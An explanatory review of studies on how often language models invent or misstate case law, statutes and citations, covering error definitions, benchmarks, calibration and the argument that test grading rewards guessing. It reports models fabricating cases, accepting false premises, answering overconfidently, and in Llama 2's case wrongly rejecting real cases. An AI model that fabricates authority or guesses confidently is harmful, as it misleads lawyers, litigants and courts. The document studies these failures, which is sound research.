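# How Reliable Are Language Models on Legal and Regulatory Questions?

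## What counts as an error when a language model answers a legal question?

Lawyers, officials and people without a lawyer now put legal questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The answers read well and are often right, but some include law that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers in 2023 for submitting court decisions and quotations that ChatGPT had made up. Researchers call this hallucination. Their published error rates differ greatly, partly because they test different models and questions and partly because they do not all count the same things as hallucinations.

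*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) explains that a language model is in effect a probability distribution over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It learned those probabilities from a training corpus close to the size of the internet. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a court case exists, and because citations follow a rigid format, a false one can look exactly like a true one.

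### Authority, holdings and citations

Under the American federal and state constitutions, legislatures enact statutes, agencies issue regulations using powers that statutes give them, and courts apply both. Court decisions also become law, because later courts have to follow precedent. A lawyer needs to know whether a source binds the court that will hear the case. Georgetown Law's *Which Court Is Binding?* (2017) separates binding authority, which a court must follow, from persuasive authority, which it may follow or ignore. This is usually easy to determine for statutes but takes more work for cases. Illinois statutes bind in Illinois, as the University of Illinois law library notes. Higher courts bind the lower courts of their own state or federal circuit (a regional group of federal courts), according to the Chapman University law library, and usually no others. So a California ruling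 on California law can be real and accurately quoted but not binding in Ohio.

The binding part of a court decision is its holding, the point of law the court had to settle to resolve the dispute. Other remarks in the opinion are dicta, which lower courts need not follow. Holdings can be hard to distinguish from dicta. Criminal Legal News points out that courts often fail to label their holdings, and the UNC School of Government's *Holding or Dicta?* (2020) quotes a 1952 law review article which objected that the only strictly necessary statement in an appellate opinion is the order. When a model is asked to state a holding, graders will therefore sometimes have no undisputed answer to compare the model's answer with.

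Case citations follow a regular format. *How to Find a Case with the Citation* (Dingledy, 2024) gives the example *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), which refers to a 1954 decision in volume 347 of the United States Reports, at page 483. Lawyers often add a pincite, the exact page that supports their point. In *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), the opinion begins on page 762 and the pincite is 767. "10th Cir." means that the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit decided the case.

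A closed-book model answers using only what it learned in training. Most legal research products add a search, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial research tools, describes RAG as two steps. First, a search system selects documents that seem relevant to the question. Then the language model uses the question and those documents to write an answer. If asked when a court decided an obscure case, a closed-book model may give a realistic but wrong year, whereas a RAG system can look the case up and copy the date. However, the search can still return the wrong document, or the model can misread the right one.

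### Unfaithful to what?

Dahl and colleagues distinguish three ways a model's answer can be unfaithful. It can conflict with the prompt, as when a lawyer pastes in an opinion and the model's summary mischaracterizes it. It can also lack any basis in the training data, as when a firm trains a model on its own memos and the model writes something they don't support. By this standard, even a true statement can be a hallucination. Their example is a model trained only on *Pride and Prejudice* that supplies Voldemort's real name. Finally, an answer can conflict with the law as it stands.

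For legal questions, the last kind matters most, and it is the only kind Dahl and colleagues measure. A misstatement of binding law is no use to a lawyer, but they argue that lawyers might welcome some of the other kinds, since a new analogy for a brief may have no precedent in the training data.

Staying faithful to the user's question can make an answer wrong about the law. The clearest case is a false-premise question, which assumes something untrue about the law, so a good answer has to contradict the user. Magesh and colleagues gave Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searches a legal database, a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage. The product accepted the premise and added further false details.

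### Correctness and groundedness

Labeling answers only as hallucinated or not suits RAG systems badly, because users want answers that are both true and supported by real authority. Magesh and colleagues therefore code answers in two steps. They first code an answer as correct if it is accurate and relevant, incorrect if it contains any factual inaccuracy, and a refusal if the system declines to answer or gives an irrelevant reply. They then code each correct answer as grounded if its key statements cite legal documents that support them, misgrounded if the cited documents do not support the statements or do not apply, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. A hallucination is any answer that is incorrect or misgrounded.

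Their worked example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 576 U.S. 644 (2015) | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, 384 U.S. 436 (1966) | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucination |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
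| No such right exists | Incorrect | Not coded | Hallucination |
| The system declines to answer | Refusal | Not coded | Incomplete |

*Obergefell* recognized the right to same-sex marriage, as Reberkenny recounts in *11 years after Obergefell, marriage equality remains under scrutiny* (2026). *Miranda* concerns the warnings police must give suspects. A reader who relied on the answer citing *Miranda* would have the law right but would embarrass themselves by putting the citation in a brief. The answer with no citation does not count as a hallucination because it asserts nothing false, though it leaves the reader to find the authority.

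The top row is accurate only while *Obergefell* stands. It still stood in June 2026, after a failed bid to overturn it, according to The Advocate's *Marriage equality turns 11 as conservatives renew their attacks* (2026). In abortion law, where the precedent did change, Magesh and colleagues found LexisNexis's research product, Lexis+ AI, applying the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The product linked to a different case that described *Casey*. That case was real and had not been overturned, so a reader who checked only that the link worked would have missed the error.

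The scheme favors short answers, because one false detail makes a long answer incorrect, while a true answer that covers only part of the question counts as correct. Computer scientists also use "grounded" differently, for an answer that sticks to the retrieved documents even if they don't apply to the question. If the search returns a case from the wrong state and the model reports it accurately, the answer is grounded in the computing sense but misgrounded under this scheme.

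Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, want a finer breakdown of errors. In their main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The rule is real and does set a 30-day limit for appeals, but the next subparagraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The paper lists eight kinds of failure that a single error rate doesn't distinguish, including citing a dissent as if it were controlling law, importing law from the wrong jurisdiction and ignoring the stage a case has reached. Its pilot consists of 18 answers that Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote themselves, so it doesn't measure how often models fail in these ways. The scheme of Magesh and colleagues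 would already mark the 30-day answer as incorrect, so the longer list mostly adds a record of why the answer failed.

### Five ways to get a citation wrong

Answers can also fail one citation at a time. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort false case citations into five kinds, drawing on errors in real court filings:

- A non-existent case. A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", and no such case exists.
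- A mismatched name. One model-written citation read *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348. That volume and page belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*
- A wrong pincite. The case is right, but the page does not contain the quotation or support the point.
- An altered quotation. The words in quotation marks are not the court's, even if the meaning survives. In one test item "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions".
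- Misrepresented content. The case is real but does not support the statement. An attorney cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule on what a defamation plaintiff must show, and the opinion contains nothing on the subject.

A reader can usually catch the first two in a minute by typing the volume, reporter and page into CourtListener or Google Scholar, both free, and comparing the case name that comes up. A blank result doesn't prove an error. Liu and colleagues ran 27,949 distinct citations from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 through CourtListener, and about a tenth returned nothing, mostly because they used the private numbering of the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis. Catching an altered quotation requires a text search of the opinion. Pincites are awkward to check because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. Misrepresented content takes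 the longest to check, since the reader has to open the case, understand it and compare it with the claim. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to notice.

Models make similar errors with statutes and regulations. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for agents (models that plan, call tools such as search and work through several steps), distinguishes four. A model can invent a provision, such as Article 1300 of a civil code that has 1,260 articles. It can attribute the wrong content to a real article. It can mistake the rank of a source, for instance by treating a local regulation as if it overrode a superior statute. It can also cite the right article but the wrong paragraph.

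### Why the definition moves the number

Suppose a research product returns 100 answers. Two cite a case that does not exist, eight cite only real cases but misstate the law, ten state the law correctly but cite a source that does not support it, fifteen are correct but cite no source, and the other 65 are fine. A vendor that counts only invented cases would report a hallucination rate of 2%. Magesh and colleagues would also count the misstatements of law and the unsupported citations, and report 20%. A strict law-firm partner who wants a source for everything would say 35%.

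Vendors have used the word "hallucination" loosely. According to Magesh and colleagues, one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another meant plausible responses that are completely false. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was defensible only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues observe that, by that standard, a tool that answered every query with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would never hallucinate. Under the researchers' own definition, the two companies' products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

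Researchers also use narrow definitions of error, though careful ones disclose this. Liu and colleagues counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names as false citations in documents drafted by OpenAI models. They found rates of 1.23% for a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o and 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1, and they call these results a conservative lower bound.

### Per claim or per answer

The unit of counting matters as much as the definition of an error. Many researchers split an answer into claims, the smallest factual statements that can be checked separately. The answer "In 2015 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that states must license same-sex marriages" makes three claims, about the date, the vote and the holding. The vote was actually five to four, so the claim-level rate, the share of claims that are wrong or unsupported, is one in three. The answer-level rate is the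 share of answers with at least one such claim, so the whole answer counts as an error.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports both rates for eight RAG systems built on models that are a generation or more old. On questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, GPT-5 with a keyword search had a claim-level rate of 1.5% and an answer-level rate of 20.1%. GPT-4 with a search that matches meaning had twice the claim-level rate, 3.0%, but the same answer-level rate. The answer-level rates were equal because GPT-5's answers were longer, averaging 17.9 claims compared with 6.9 for GPT-4.

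Das and colleagues also give a strict version of each rate, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts, while the ordinary version also counts claims that the evidence doesn't address. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), a benchmark built from New York appellate decisions, makes this distinction by labeling claims as supported, refuted or not found. If a court affirmed a judgment and the model says it reversed, the claim is refuted. If the model adds a filing date that the opinion never mentions, the claim is not found, although it could be true.

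A strict rate should therefore never exceed the ordinary one, but it sometimes does in the results of Das and colleagues. For GPT-5 with keyword search on Luxembourg's civil code, the ordinary answer-level rate is 8.3% and the strict rate is 16.6%. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), an earlier benchmark paper by Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, probably explains why. Its hallucination measure, whose values match the ordinary claim-level rates, does not count any claim that the retrieved text supports, even if the claim differs from the reference answer. The strict measure apparently does count such claims. A published formula may therefore not show what each claim was checked against.

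The two kinds of rate are linked by simple arithmetic if errors are independent. Let $p$ be the chance that any one citation is false and $n$ the number of citations in a document. Each citation is sound with probability $1-p$, so all of them are sound with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one false citation is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 1.23% of citations are false, a brief with 20 citations has about a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation. At 6.57%, the chance is about 74%. To get that chance below 5%, the error rate would have to fall below about one citation in 390.

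Independence is a strong assumption. If the citations in a brief were always either all false or all sound, the chance of a bad brief would be just $p$. The figures from Das and colleagues allow a rough check. GPT-5 with keyword search on the GDPR averaged 17.9 claims per answer, with 1.5% of claims unsupported. The formula then gives an answer-level error rate of about 24%, close to the measured 20.1%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, averaged 6.1 claims per answer on the civil code, with 17.9% unsupported. The formula gives about 70%, but the measured rate was 45.8%. The small model's errors clustered, with no unsupported claims in 91 of its 168 answers and two or more in 44. Variation in answer length also makes the true rate lower than the formula's.

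So 22% and 74% probably somewhat overestimate the share of 20-citation briefs that would contain a false case. Clustering does not affect the average number of false citations per brief, which is $np$, or about 0.25 at the lower error rate and 1.3 at the higher one.

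## How often do models invent court cases from memory, and are newer models better?

Dahl and colleagues made the first large measurement in 2023. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 4 and ChatGPT 3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all without access to outside sources. These models have since been superseded, so their error rates are out of date, but the study's findings about which cases models get wrong are still useful.

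### A random sample of federal cases

The researchers drew 5,000 published decisions from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals, and the district courts, where most federal cases start. They spread the sample across years, and across circuits and states for the lower courts, so it includes many old and little-known disputes. They asked each model 14 kinds of question, from whether a case exists to what it held, for a total of more than 800,000 queries.

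For nine kinds of question, such as which judge wrote the opinion, the researchers took reference answers from existing databases. The other five, which include the facts of a case and its central holding, had no reference answers. For these, the researchers used 100 cases per court level and asked each question twice, with the model set to vary its output. ChatGPT 4 then judged whether the two answers contradicted each other, which would mean at least one was wrong.

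ChatGPT 4 was wrong on 58% of the questions with a reference answer, and Llama 2 on 88%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a review written for lawyers, reports 69% for ChatGPT 3.5. Declining to answer did not count as an error.

The rates behind these averages vary widely. The table gives ChatGPT 4's rates from Dahl and colleagues. The prompts began with three worked examples, except those for the last row, which had none.

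| Question about a real case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | Not asked |
| Name a case it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What is its central holding? (contradictory answers) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

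Some of these rates tell us less than they seem to. Every case in the existence test was real, so a model that always answered yes would get a perfect score, and the models tended to answer yes even for made-up cases. The zero for Supreme Court cases in the second row also tells us little, because the prompt included the citation and only Supreme Court decisions appear in the *U.S. Reports*. On whether a court affirmed or reversed, random guessing would get 50%.

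The last row measures how often a model contradicts itself. Dahl and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the error rate, since a model that repeats the same mistake escapes detection. In principle it could also be too high, because a model that was wrong at random 30% of the time could contradict itself on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of questions. In practice the method seems to have missed many more errors than it overcounted. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the stated holdings by hand against Westlaw. The contradiction test had flagged 185 of them as hallucinated, but only 42 of the 300 were correct. The full set of answers was probably worse, because the team had favored unflagged answers when choosing the 300.

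### Which cases the models got wrong

On the questions with reference answers, Dahl and colleagues found the fewest errors for Supreme Court cases and the most for district court cases. This is a problem for ordinary litigants, whose cases start in district court and rarely reach the Supreme Court.

Among Supreme Court cases, too, the models made fewer errors on more prominent ones. The researchers measured prominence with PageRank, which scores a case by how many other cases cite it and how heavily cited those cases are. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply at around the 90th percentile of prominence.

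The models also did best on cases from the 1950s and 1960s, and worst on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases. Errors on recent decisions matter especially to lawyers, because a new ruling can displace earlier law. When the researchers asked for the years in which 279 Supreme Court cases were overruled, ChatGPT 4 got 73% wrong even when given worked examples.

Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and its neighbors, and on three circuits in the Northeast. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. So a court's prominence doesn't fully explain how well the models did, or at least lawyers' sense of prominence doesn't match what the models learned in training.

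The wrong answers also followed patterns. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, Llama 2 named Joseph Story far too often, and PaLM 2 tended to name John McLean, a justice better known for his dissents. A user who saw only one such answer could not detect the pattern.

### False premises and misplaced confidence

The same study included false-premise questions. In one version, the researchers asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented. In the other, they asked when the Supreme Court overruled a case it had never overruled. A model passed if it did not supply the requested information.

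| Model | Invented a Supreme Court dissent | Invented an overruling year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4 | 69% | 53% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 34% | 82% |
| PaLM 2 | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 3% |

Llama 2's near-perfect score is misleading because the model often rejected the question by answering that the case or the justice didn't exist, when both did. With worked examples in the prompt, it labeled every real case in the existence test as nonexistent. A model can score well on this test by rejecting every question and on the existence test by accepting every case as real, so the two results need to be read together.

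Wrong answers would do less harm if users could tell when a model was unsure. To test for this, Dahl and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They took ten further answers to each question with the output set to vary, and used the share that agreed with the model's main answer as its confidence. They summarized the mismatch as expected calibration error. In its standard form, this sorts $N$ answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

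$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(b)-\text{acc}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. A score of zero is perfect. PaLM 2 scored 0.057, ChatGPT 3.5 0.099, ChatGPT 4 0.190 and Llama 2 0.421, and the models erred toward overconfidence.

ChatGPT 4 made the fewest errors but was worse calibrated than two weaker models. When asked who wrote Supreme Court opinions, it was right about 20% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.443. That implies an average confidence of around 64%, meaning it kept giving the same wrong name. PaLM 2 got essentially every appeals court citation wrong, yet its calibration error on that task was just 0.004, because it gave a different wrong citation nearly every time. Asking a model the same question several times would therefore have exposed PaLM 2's invented answers but many fewer of ChatGPT 4's.

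Confidence here means the consistency of a model's answers. LLRX overstates the study's findings when it reports no correlation between a model's expressed confidence and its accuracy. Dahl and colleagues did not measure how sure the answers sounded, and for PaLM 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, consistency tracked accuracy fairly well.

### Eight generations of ChatGPT

People usually ask a chatbot to draft something, and the model supplies the cases; few ask it about a randomly chosen case. To test this kind of use, Liu and colleagues collected real court filings that contained AI-generated false citations and worked backward to prompts that could have produced them. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, dating from late 2023 to late 2025.

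One prompt asks the model to write an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff should have to pay court fees, and to cite relevant cases. It describes the plaintiff's finances, including a joint bank account used only for household expenses. In total, the models produced more than 8,000 case citations, about 11 per document, and the researchers checked them all in CourtListener and Westlaw.

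Around 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The researchers compared the GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 rates by bootstrapping, which resamples the data many times to see how much a result could vary by chance, and reported a p-value of 0.001.

These rates are all lower bounds, because the experiment counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names as false. The documents could also cite many real cases for rules the courts never stated, given how badly the 2023 models did at stating holdings, but the experiment didn't measure how many.

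The newer models also cited more cases per document, which leaves more room for error, and the cases were less famous. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited more than 500 times. For GPT-4o, the figure fell as low as 105. A lesser-known case with similar facts may help a litigant more than a landmark, but it is harder to check, because a lawyer has to look it up and it may not be in a free database.

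The shift toward obscure cases makes GPT-4o's low error rate more impressive, because sticking to landmark cases is an easy way to avoid false citations. GPT-4o cited the least famous cases of any of the models and still invented the fewest.

### Why the two studies' rates differ so much

The error rates of 58% for ChatGPT 4 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 come from different studies, so they don't show that errors fell by about nine-tenths. GPT-3.5 was in both studies, and its error rate was 69% in one and about 25% in the other. The exact releases may differ, but most of that gap must come from differences between the tests.

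The biggest difference between the studies is who chooses the cases. Dahl and colleagues asked about randomly chosen cases, including thousands that the models had barely seen in training. In the drafting experiment, a model could cite the cases best covered in its training data. Both studies count a wrong volume number as an error, but only the first counts naming the wrong judge. The first also measures errors per answer, and the second per citation.

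A model could therefore do very well on the drafting test and still be unable to say who wrote an opinion or what it held. The drafting rates are relevant to whether a brief contains made-up cases. The older test better matches asking a chatbot to explain a particular case from memory, but it covers only obsolete models.

### Is the problem shrinking?

Liu and colleagues conclude that false citation rates are not consistently falling from one generation to the next, which is true of the eight models they tested. But GPT-5.1's rate was about a quarter of GPT-3.5's. Over the long run, rates fell substantially and then partly rose again.

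The reversal looks real, though the p-value probably overstates the certainty. The comparison uses the best GPT-4o release, and the lowest of several measured rates tends to be low partly by chance. False citations also often cluster in particular documents, so if the resampling treated each citation as independent, it understated the uncertainty. Still, a fivefold difference is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

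It is less clear how far the finding extends to other models. Each of the eight was the default for free ChatGPT users at the time, which makes them a sensible choice for studying litigants without lawyers, but they weren't necessarily OpenAI's best models. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post about the study, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson limit the claim to free and low-cost models. They suggest that providers could have these models decline legal work they aren't capable of, or pass it to a stronger model. It is reasonable to guess that a stronger model would have done better on the 92 prompts, but they didn't test this.

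The models also seem to have worked from memory, though this isn't certain. The description of the drafting experiment mentions no search tool, while the same paper lists the search tools that its citation-checking agents could use. Liu and colleagues also recommend adding built-in citation checks to free models. If GPT-5.1 did have access to search, the 6.57% figure would be much more worrying, because a single lookup can reveal that a case doesn't exist.

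The experiment covers one company's models and stops in late 2025. The paper includes a 2026 model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but only to check citations in other people's briefs. How well it does that is a poor guide to how often it would invent a case when drafting. The drafting results are good evidence that newer models aren't automatically better, but they don't show much about how the strongest current models behave.

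### What later models can recall

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, widened the comparison to 21 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025 and all without search. They had language models turn each of 1,000 US court opinions from the past decade into questions a lawyer might ask. One question is which precedents would help in the case of a passenger in New Jersey whose car the police searched without a warrant. The answer key is the list of cases the court cited in the real opinion.

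The highest score was only 6.8 out of 100, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.2 and GPT-5-mini scored 1.8. These are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list) with recall (the share of the court's list that the model found). If the court cited 13 cases and the model named five, one of which was on the list, precision would be 20%, recall about 8% and F1 about 11. Even the best model scored lower than that on average.

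The rest were not necessarily invented. There are many real precedents on car searches, and a good lawyer might choose ones that this court didn't mention. Chen and colleagues say the court's list isn't the only acceptable answer. They had reviewers sort a sample of the unmatched citations into invented, garbled, irrelevant and potentially useful, but they don't report how many fell into each category, so the benchmark has no fabrication rate to compare with the 6.57%.

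Their headline measure, the misleading answer rate, is easy to misread for the same reason. It is the share of answers scoring 40 or less that named a specific case instead of admitting uncertainty. The rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models, and 89% for GPT-5-mini, so the models rarely held back when their answers failed to match. The prompt encouraged this by telling them to act as legal research experts and list the relevant authorities directly.

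Another task gave models an anonymized account of a case's facts and asked them to name the case. Most models scored around 40, but the scoring rules award 40 points for naming the wrong case, so most of them recognized very little. GPT-5-mini did much better, with 74. I hesitate to call that progress because a model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 53 while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42, which is hard to believe.

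 GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can make mistakes when matching case names.

The low citation scores are more reliable, because a program calculated them by matching volume and page numbers. Neither larger size nor legal training raised the scores much. Llama 3.1 scored 1.5 with 8 billion parameters and 3.8 with 70 billion, and SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal text, also scored 3.8.

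### Why models guess

The best-known explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. The paper traces the problem to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to be more useful, often by rewarding good answers.

Their argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Take a mix of statements, half true and half false, and sort them by whether the model gives them a high or a low probability. If this sorts many of them wrongly, the model must also produce falsehoods when it writes:

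$$\text{err}\;\geq\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the share of statements sorted wrongly. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. A case has one correct volume and page and a vast number of wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is close to zero. If 10% of citations are sorted wrongly, at least about 20% of the citations the model writes will be false.

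Models have the most trouble telling true statements from false ones when the facts are arbitrary, because no pattern can predict them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the number of things seen only once is a good guide to how many haven't been seen at all. Volume and page numbers in case citations are much like birthdays. No one could work out from the dispute in *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* that the opinion starts on page 348 of volume 995.

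This doesn't make false citations unavoidable. Dahl and colleagues cite earlier work, including a paper by Kalai and Vempala, for the view that some hallucination is inevitable. The 2025 paper limits that claim to pretrained models. A system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. That leaves the question of why post-training doesn't teach models to say "I don't know" more often.

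Kalai and colleagues argue that models invent answers because of how they are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever $p$ is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

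They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,$$

which simplifies to $p>t$. With a threshold of 95%, a false citation would cost 19 points. At the rates from the drafting experiment, GPT-4o's citations would earn about 0.75 points each and GPT-5.1's would lose about 0.3. Under ordinary grading they would earn 0.99 and 0.93, and the difference would hardly show.

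### How well the legal results fit

The pretraining half of the explanation fits the legal data well. The models made the fewest errors on famous cases, which appear often in training text, and did badly on the newest cases, which had had little time to accumulate mentions. The poor results for the D.C. Circuit are harder to explain. None of these studies counted how often each case appeared in the training data, so the fit is only qualitative.

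Some evidence also suggests that models' willingness to answer can change separately from their knowledge. When Dahl and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, its error rate was 0% without examples and 100% with three worked examples at the start of the prompt. The examples can't have erased an accurate memory of thousands of opinions, so the model was presumably declining to answer until they showed it that a quotation was expected.

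Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach and told three small open models not to guess when they were unsure of a citation. The misleading answer rate fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98% for Mistral 7B. Correct citations stayed close to zero for all three. The instruction made two of the models decline to answer more often but didn't help any of them recall the right citation, which is roughly what the theory predicts.

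The claim about grading is harder to test with these data. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterward. The overconfidence that Dahl and colleagues found in finished chat models is consistent with that. But nobody has trained otherwise identical models under different grading rules and compared their legal citations. The theory also doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o, since both had the incentive to guess.

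Longer reasoning alone probably won't fix citations. It did help in an example from Kalai and colleagues, where DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and got it right. A model can't work out a page number this way. In the citation test, the reasoning model o4-mini scored 5.7 and GPT-4o-mini 2.4, but GPT-5-mini, which also reasons, scored only 1.8.

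Search gives a model the fact it is missing. LLRX describes a randomized trial by Schwarcz and colleagues in which 127 law students worked with a search-based legal tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview without search, or with no AI. The students using o1-preview produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations, while those using the search-based tool had about as many hallucinations as students working without AI. The two tools ran on different systems, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the difference came from search.

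## How accurately do models state statutes, regulatory thresholds and deadlines?

Questions about statutes and regulations should be easier to check than questions about cases, because the law is a published text and much of it consists of exact numbers. A model can still fail to recall what a provision says, find the one that governs, or apply it correctly to the facts.

A model could wrongly say that someone doesn't qualify for a benefit if it relied on an expired test. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a section of Vermont law on extended benefits for workers who have used up ordinary unemployment benefits. The section has two wage tests in consecutive paragraphs. One requires total wages of at least 1.5 times the wages in the worker's best quarter, but it covers only benefit years that began before March 7, 1993. The current test requires total wages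 of more than 40 times the weekly benefit. A worker who earned $14,000, including $10,000 in one quarter, and receives $310 a week passes the current test, which requires more than $12,400. The same worker would fail the expired test, which requires at least $15,000.

### Answering from memory

Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, tested two small models from 2024 on 6,853 yes/no questions about housing law in more than 50 American jurisdictions. The answers came from a database of eviction laws that legally trained researchers had compiled by searching each jurisdiction's statutes. The researchers gave the models varying amounts of help:

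| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48.2% | 58.8% |
| The question and GPT-3.5's guess at the relevant rules | 68.5% | 70.2% |
| The question and a statute found by search | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| The question and the right statute | 78.0% | 75.3% |

GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse than a coin flip when given only the question. But most of its improvement over that score came from a passage that an older model had written without looking anything up, and for Llama that passage helped slightly more than a retrieved statute did. Presumably many states have similar rules, so guessing the usual rule often gives the right answer. Accuracy on yes/no questions is therefore a poor measure of how well a model recalls a particular state's law.

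*AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) tested models on state unemployment insurance laws. Its benchmark, LaborBench, is based on the 2023 edition of a 200-page comparison of these laws. US Department of Labor lawyers spend about six months on each update of the comparison. The benchmark includes questions such as whether a state lets claimants have income tax withheld from their benefits. On the yes/no questions, three models from 2024 averaged 53.6% without search. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest, at 56%, by mostly answering no, and it identified only 11% of the cases where the answer was yes.

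*TaxPraBen* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese tax practice, tests recall more directly by asking models to recite tax articles. Closed models such as ERNIE-3.5 often came close to the official wording, while most open models paraphrased it or left parts out. On open-ended questions, models with less knowledge of tax law sometimes stated nonexistent rules or wrong rates.

### Finding the provision that governs

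Search helps only if it returns the right text. In the housing test, the best search method put at least one relevant statute in its top ten results for 69% of questions, and all the relevant statutes for 39%. Zheng and colleagues searched only the statutes of the state in question, which made the task easier.

GPT-4o-mini's scores suggest that finding the statute wasn't the main obstacle. Its accuracy rose by only about six points when it was given the right statute instead of the retrieved one, and it still got 22% of questions wrong. Some of those errors may come from the dataset. The researchers split multiple-choice questions into several yes/no questions that shared the same list of statutes, so the "right" statute may not always have contained the answer.

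Hariri and Ho checked 30 search-based answers by hand. The search had returned the right section in 28 of them, but the model cited that section in only 22. When the citation was right, the yes/no answer was right 79% of the time. The sample is small, but it shows that the search can miss the right section, and that the model can pick the wrong section from the results or misread the right one. Across all the yes/no questions, search raised average accuracy from 53.6% to 65.6%.

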